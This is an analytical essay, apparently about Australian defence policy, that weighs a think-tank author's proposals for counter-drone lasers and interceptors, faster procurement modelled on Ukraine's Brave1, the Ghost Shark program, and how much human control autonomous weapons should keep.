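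Davis wants to "flip the economics" of counter-drone defence, a phrase he takes from Molloy, so that shooting down a drone costs less than the drone. He quotes Andreas Schwer, chief executive of the Australian weapons company EOS, as saying that a missile costs $500,000 to $1 million, a rocket $15,000 to $25,000, a cannon round around $150 and a laser shot $1. Davis concludes that directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and high-power microwaves, are the best solution.

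Schwer's comparison favours lasers, which EOS makes. It gives the price per shot, but a defender needs to know the price per drone destroyed. Cannons fire in bursts, and 100 rounds at $150 each cost as much as the cheaper rocket. The comparison also leaves out misses and the cost of buying the weapon, which matters most for the laser because its shots are cheap.

In September 2026, the US Army awarded AeroVironment a US$464.8 million contract for laser weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). The contract adds about US$465 to the cost of each shot if the lasers fire a million shots over their lifetime, and more than US$46,000 if they fire 10,000. A laser guarding an Australian fuel depot might never fire, in which case its cost per shot would be of little use to the government in deciding whether to buy it.

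Davis makes a fuller and more careful case for lasers in ASPI's *Light speed weapons* (2026). He argues that a laser with a stable power supply has effectively unlimited shots, while a missile battery can run out of missiles. But he adds that lasers only work at short range and in direct line of sight, and that smoke, rain, fog and cloud weaken the beam. EOS's Apollo laser can destroy a drone at up to 3 km, so bases, depots and radar sites would each need at least one. He doesn't discuss northern Australia's wet season, which seems like an obvious difficulty.

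Lasers have also seen little combat. As of late March 2026, Davis could find no formal confirmation that anyone had used a laser or microwave weapon in that year's Iran war. He presents them as a complement to missiles, and in The Strategist's *War at the speed of light* he suggests using them mainly to defend ships and fixed sites. Fixed sites are probably the best place to start, because a laser there can run on external power.

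His other preference, electronic warfare, can stop many drones cheaply by jamming their radio links or satellite navigation, but not drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. High-power microwaves are more promising against those drones because the microwaves disrupt or damage their electronics.

The June 2026 article in The Strategist proposes that Australia build at least 10,000 interceptors, for perhaps A$100 million, similar to the Sting that Ukraine already uses in large numbers. The Sting is a small electric interceptor that a pilot steers into an incoming drone. It costs US$2,100, and one company makes thousands a month. The proposed budget allows A$10,000 for each Australian interceptor, more than three times the Ukrainian price, which leaves some room for higher Australian wages.

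Even 10,000 interceptors might not last long. Russia launched nearly 900 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine on 24 March 2026, and at that rate Australia would use up its stock in 11 days if every interceptor hit. China would find it much harder to launch that many at Australia because it would need ships or bases far from its own coast. The interceptors also need trained pilots close to what they defend, and Davis accepts that Australia might have to expand the force or cut something else to provide those pilots.

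Interceptors look like a better option than lasers for the next few years, because they have worked in a large war and Australia could make them quickly. But their low price doesn't make Davis's middle layer workable. A Sting is cheap partly because it launches from the ground and flies only a short way, and it couldn't patrol the Timor Sea. Ukraine's experience supports using cheap drones around the bases much more than using them far out over the water.

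### What Australia funded in 2026

The 2026 program raises the ceiling for counter-drone defence by A$4 billion to A$7 billion, according to AAP's *May funding be with you*. The program's priorities include protecting Australian sites and critical infrastructure, which is close to what Davis asked for. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Melbourne* (2026), Conroy said the money would go through Land 156, the ADF's main counter-drone project, and a directed-energy program.

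The first contracts fund both laser and kinetic weapons. The Department of Defence gave AIM Defence A$21.3 million to develop a portable laser called Fractl and SYPAQ A$10.4 million for an interceptor drone, the Corvo Strike. In July it added A$5.7 million for EOS's Slinger, which combines a laser-guided rocket with a machine gun, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Third Mission Syracuse contract announced* (2026). The laser received 57 per cent of the A$37.4 million total. Australia and Japan also tested a jointly developed laser in South Australia in August.

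Conroy, like Davis, compared the cost of weapons with the cost of the drones they destroy, and used the comparison to justify the spending. He said countries were firing A$3 million missiles at A$100,000 drones, and that the new systems would destroy drones for "tens of thousands of dollars". The advantage depends heavily on the price of the drone. Davis puts a Shahed at US$20,000, or about A$29,000, so a A$30,000 interceptor would cost about as much as the drone it destroyed, though still far less than a A$3 million missile.

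These contracts pay for development and total about half of one per cent of the A$7 billion. When a journalist asked whether Australia would buy hundreds or thousands of the interceptors, Major General Hugh Meggitt, whose agency runs the contracts, said that was up to the program that would buy them.

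## Faster procurement and the degree of human control

Meggitt's answer about the interceptors points to a gap in how Australia buys weapons. His agency, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), can pay for a prototype, but another part of Defence decides whether to order it in quantity. Davis thinks Ukraine has a much better system for getting from a prototype to a bulk order, and he considers that system more important than any particular drone.

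Davis cites Brave1, a Ukrainian programme that connects the government and the armed forces with private developers. He says developers can use a single platform to get funding and expert advice, test their products in combat, and use the results to revise the design. Units pick their own drones and electronic warfare equipment from an online marketplace, which he compares to Amazon, instead of waiting for a central purchase. Ukraine has tried to cut the whole development cycle to a few months or even weeks.

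ASCA opened in July 2023 as a A$3.4 billion program. InnovationAus reported at the time that the government had put it inside Defence, although the Defence Strategic Review had wanted an "unencumbered entity" outside Defence. ASCA had signed more than A$137 million in contracts by the time Meggitt took over and it moved closer to Defence's operational arm, according to InnovationAus' *ASCA head Emily Hilder exits in operational shakeup*.

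Davis complains that ASCA funds a few prototypes of fairly mature technology, which Defence then buys through its traditional process. He wants it to back less mature ideas and accept that some will fail. But a drone has to work reasonably well before a soldier can test it in combat, so Brave1 probably differs from ASCA more in how soon a successful product gets orders than in how mature the technology is.

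ASCA still worked at a peacetime pace in 2026. For a pitch day on decoys and camouflage, ASCA (2026) closed its request for information on 9 June and scheduled the presentations for 5 October, almost four months later. Ukraine aims to complete a whole development cycle in that time. Companies could also apply to attend a classified briefing in November, but ASCA (2026) required attendees to have Australian citizenship and a security clearance, which may rule out people at some start-ups.

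The larger change in 2026 was to the organisation around ASCA. The government is setting up a Defence Delivery Agency to manage equipment purchases, with a 12-month transition, according to the Department of Defence's *Accelerating capability delivery* (2026). The vice chief of the ADF takes over capability development, the work of deciding what the force needs. The vice chief's group already runs ASCA and the investment program, as the defence news site EX2 points out. Having all three in one group could help a good prototype win funding. But a separate agency will then manage the purchase, so a prototype that wins funding may still stall before it is bought.

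### The Sting, from test to revision

The Sting, the cheap Ukrainian interceptor drone, is a good example of how fast the wider Ukrainian system can work, whether or not Brave1 was involved. Robert Tollast (2026) gives the drone's history in *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank.

Russia was sending some of its Geran-2 drones, a version of the Shahed, at high altitude to make Ukraine fire expensive missiles at them. From about 2024, Ukrainian developers responded by adapting FPV drones, which use racing-drone frames and motors, as interceptors. They tested one, the Sting, around October 2024, and Ukraine recorded its first kill with an interceptor drone in May 2025.

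Russia kept changing its Geran drones. It added rear-facing cameras to help them avoid interceptors, made them harder to jam and sent decoys alongside them. Ukraine worked on interceptors that could reach higher and faster targets, and these eventually hit Gerans diving at 400 km/h. By September 2025 the interceptors could bring down 150 drones from a single salvo of 800.

Russia then began using large numbers of jet-powered drones, which the cheap interceptors have little chance of catching. Analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms had predicted this shift in early 2025, before the first recorded interceptor kill, but nobody heeded their warnings.

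Seven months from test to first kill is very quick for a new kind of air defence. It is still much slower than the "matter of weeks" that Vasyl Myroshnychenko, Ukraine's ambassador to Australia, described at ASPI's June 2026 defence conference, according to The Strategist's *Learning from Ukraine*. Weeks may be realistic for an upgrade or a simple drone, but Myroshnychenko gave about 18 months for a long-range missile.

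Tollast accepts that most NATO armies take so long to test a modified item that the battlefield changes in the meantime, and he doesn't think Ukraine's approach has failed. But he traces Russia's jet drones to an industrial strategy that took years, and concludes that speed depends on engineering capability that a country builds over a long time.

The Sting's history also suggests a weakness in letting users steer development. Soldiers under attack from propeller-driven drones will ask for better ways to shoot those down, and a marketplace will reward the companies that help them. Somebody else has to work on threats that haven't arrived. That seems a reasonable job for a slower organisation like ASCA, and a reason not to turn it into a copy of Brave1.

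### What Davis would change

Davis wants Defence to replace its joint concept for robotic and autonomous systems, which dates from 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion. The navy's strategy also dates from 2020, the army's is from 2022 and the air force doesn't have one. Defence would write a single new concept with industry and government scientists, then revise it every two years along with the national strategy and the investment program. Drone warfare changes so quickly that a concept revised every two years could set a direction but not keep up with the technology.

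The technology would keep up through continuous modernisation, which means frequent hardware and software updates based on operational experience instead of rare, large upgrades. Davis envisions hardware changes within days or weeks and software changes within hours. This requires open designs that let engineers fit a new sensor or program without rebuilding the whole machine.

Davis bases the short service lives he wants on the Digital Century Series, an American proposal to replace aircraft more often. In The Strategist's *ADF autonomous warfare*, a summary of his report, he calls that series "formerly planned", so it has not been tested as a way of saving money. Shorter lives would reduce maintenance but require more frequent purchases, and he doesn't estimate either cost.

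Davis wants both continuous modernisation and a rapid build-up of large numbers of drones, which are hard to combine. Myroshnychenko told the conference that a new system is obsolete after three months. Molloy found in an August paper, quoted in Defence Connect's *Australian adaptability*, that "no technical advantage proved enduring without continuous modification". If Australia bought 10,000 drones now and had to fight in 2032, many would need new radios, sensors or software, and some would probably be useless.

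Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the head of air force capability, told the same conference that the cost per unit falls once industry produces in bulk. A factory that keeps changing its product will save less this way. A sensible compromise might be to buy modest batches regularly and pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity for a crisis.

Davis's call for more local manufacturing fits this. He wants an industry that can produce many different systems and revise them all at the same time, which he admits is "highly challenging". But he gives the idea only a short paragraph and doesn't say who would pay for it. If Tollast is right about engineering capability, local manufacturing is probably both the most important and the slowest of Davis's remedies.

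Davis also wants companies and officials to "fail fast" by trying designs early, dropping the bad ones and improving the rest. Tollast acknowledges that Ukraine's methods carry a risk of waste. A country under attack will tolerate waste more easily than a peacetime parliament that must explain failed projects to taxpayers.

Davis raises the possibility of a joint or even "whole-of-nation" drone organisation for the ADF. He takes the idea from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, whose responsibilities range from battlefield operations and training to relations with industry. Molloy (2026), in *Organisational Evolution and Strategic Adaptation*, similarly argues that new technology isn't enough unless the organisations using it also change.

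Davis raises this as a question and doesn't describe the organisation's size or powers. A Lowy Institute article has a more concrete plan for the army. Combat units would get drone platoons, brigades would get larger drone units, and an existing reserve brigade would become an autonomous warfare brigade that also handles learning and contact with industry. Converting a brigade looks easier for a small force than creating a new service, but it wouldn't put the navy's and air force's drones under the same management.

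Davis's last remedy on procurement concerns AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar 1 is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and under Pillar 2 the partners develop other advanced technology together. Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's adviser on AUKUS, acknowledged in 2025 that Pillar 2 had too many priorities. Davis would narrow Pillar 2 to autonomous systems, long-range strike, and air and missile defence. He wants the partners to cooperate on how they update equipment as well as on the equipment itself.

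In May 2026 the three countries' defence ministers announced the first Pillar 2 "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, according to Australia's Defence Ministers. This is close to what Davis recommended, because a new payload can give a vehicle a different job without a new hull.

### How fast was Ghost Shark?

Davis's best Australian example of fast procurement is Ghost Shark. Development began in 2022, and in 2025 the government signed an A$1.7 billion production contract with Anduril, an American company with a factory in Sydney. The first prototype arrived in April 2024 and the first production vehicle was complete in January 2026, according to Warsight's *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (2026).

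Davis expected Ghost Shark to enter service as early as 2026. In October Conroy said the vehicles were "rolling off the line at an increasing rate" and going to the navy, but the government's announcement gives neither the number delivered nor a date for entering service. The navy received the first one early in the year for testing and acceptance. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) distinguishes this stage from operational readiness.

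Arthur (2026) reports in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* that the payloads shown in October included sea mines and a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions. ASCA helped develop the payloads, so some of its work does reach systems in production.

Ghost Shark took about four years to go from start to first production vehicle, which is quick for a large military system, and Davis is right that the other services could learn from it. But it is also one of the expensive platforms that he thinks Defence relies on too much. The project is good evidence that Defence can move quickly on a single big project with strong political support, though much weaker evidence that Defence could buy many kinds of cheap drones and revise each every few weeks.

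### Feedback without a war

In Davis's cycle, the armed forces test a system "during operational employment" and the results go back to the designers. Ukraine gets those results from combat every day, while Australia has to rely mostly on exercises and patrols.

The army has made the 1st Armoured Regiment an experimental unit, and Australia's Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025 included FPV drones with a range of 20 km. Davis sees no sign yet that such trials have led the army to adopt a broad range of autonomous systems, and he calls its approach the opposite of Ukraine's.

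Exercises can still teach a good deal, such as whether a radio link survives jamming and which parts break after a few weeks at sea. The Bluebottles' ordinary patrols presumably provide some of this information. It is much harder to imitate an enemy who studies a drone and counters it in an unexpected way. Russia did this to Ukraine's interceptors, first forcing improvements and then outpacing them. A permanent opposing team with its own engineers and budget could partly imitate such an enemy, though it would have to guess what China would do.

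Australia could also learn more from Ukraine directly. In a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Molloy describes learning between countries as "largely unstructured and fragmented". Myroshnychenko suggested that Australia and Ukraine work together on electronic warfare and uncrewed systems, and they signed a security agreement in September 2026. If Ukraine used more Australian drones, their makers would get more feedback from combat, although it would concern Russian jamming and mostly short flights over land.

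### In the loop or on the loop

A person in the loop controls or approves each action a machine takes, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. The Strategist argues that the ADF may have to move from the first arrangement to the second, because an enemy will jam communications and satellite navigation. A remote pilot can't fly a Ghost Bat, or a large surveillance drone like the Triton, over a link that keeps failing. The aircraft would therefore have to make more of the important decisions itself.

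But a supervisor also needs a working link. If the enemy cuts it completely, nobody can intervene, and the machine continues with the instructions it had at launch. Davis's 2025 report more accurately calls this "starting the loop", meaning that a person tells the system to do something and it then does it. People would make the important decisions before launch: where the machine may go, what it may attack and when it has to turn back.

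Davis writes that Australia's approach keeps humans "always 'on the loop'", in line with its legal and ethical obligations. He accepts that these obligations are unavoidable but thinks the focus on them, together with caution about the technology, slows the ADF. He wants the ADF to move faster while still meeting its obligations, though he doesn't explain how or say which decisions a machine could make alone.

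The Strategist acknowledges that Australia has to comply with international humanitarian law and that its political leaders need oversight of fast-moving operations. The article also recommends that senior commanders delegate more decisions about using autonomous systems down the chain of command. This would make oversight harder, because a junior officer might have to answer for an attack that a machine carried out while out of contact. Hogan raised accountability as a possible barrier, and said the amount of autonomy would depend on the "social licence" the Australian public was willing to grant.

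Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, which is much easier in some places than in others. An interceptor defending a remote base against incoming missiles has few civilian objects to confuse with its target, but an armed boat in the straits north of Australia would be surrounded by tankers, ferries and fishing vessels. Setting the degree of human control separately for each weapon and area would make more sense than moving the whole force to human-on-the-loop control.

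The technology is probably not ready either. Noah Sylvia (2026), in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, finds that Ukraine mostly uses AI for narrow tasks, such as tracking an object in a video feed or navigating without satellites. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory engage drones by themselves, but their crews rarely if ever use this mode. Technicians and users told Sylvia that it was immature and largely ineffective because they lacked good training data. Russia also keeps changing its drones, which makes training expensive, so he expects remote operators to keep control for some time.

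The Straits Times' opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones in June 2026 to hit many targets around Mariupol without human intervention. The drones were programmed to lock on to their targets, so people may well have chosen the kind of target and the area beforehand. If so, the strikes are an example of humans starting the loop, and they fit Sylvia's finding that AI does best at narrow tasks.

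Sylvia gives more of the credit for Ukraine's success to the integration of systems and data. His main example is DELTA, which began as a shared picture of the battlefield and now helps with tasks ranging from targeting to planning. But Ukraine's forces and innovators are fairly decentralised, which often makes reliable data hard to get, even for routine purposes.

Davis admires Brave1's decentralised marketplace but also wants AI to interpret data at machine speed, and these aims are in tension. If units buy from hundreds of small suppliers, the data will arrive in many different formats unless somebody imposes common standards. Sylvia advises Britain to put a strong authority in charge of integration. That advice is a better argument for a joint drone organisation in Australia than Davis's comparison with the Unmanned Systems Forces.

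Hogan told the ASPI conference that "data isn't the problem" for Australia, and that the obstacles were software, culture and how much autonomy people would allow. Ukraine needs autonomy more urgently and has far more combat data, yet a shortage of good data is one of the main reasons its turret crews still aim by remote control.
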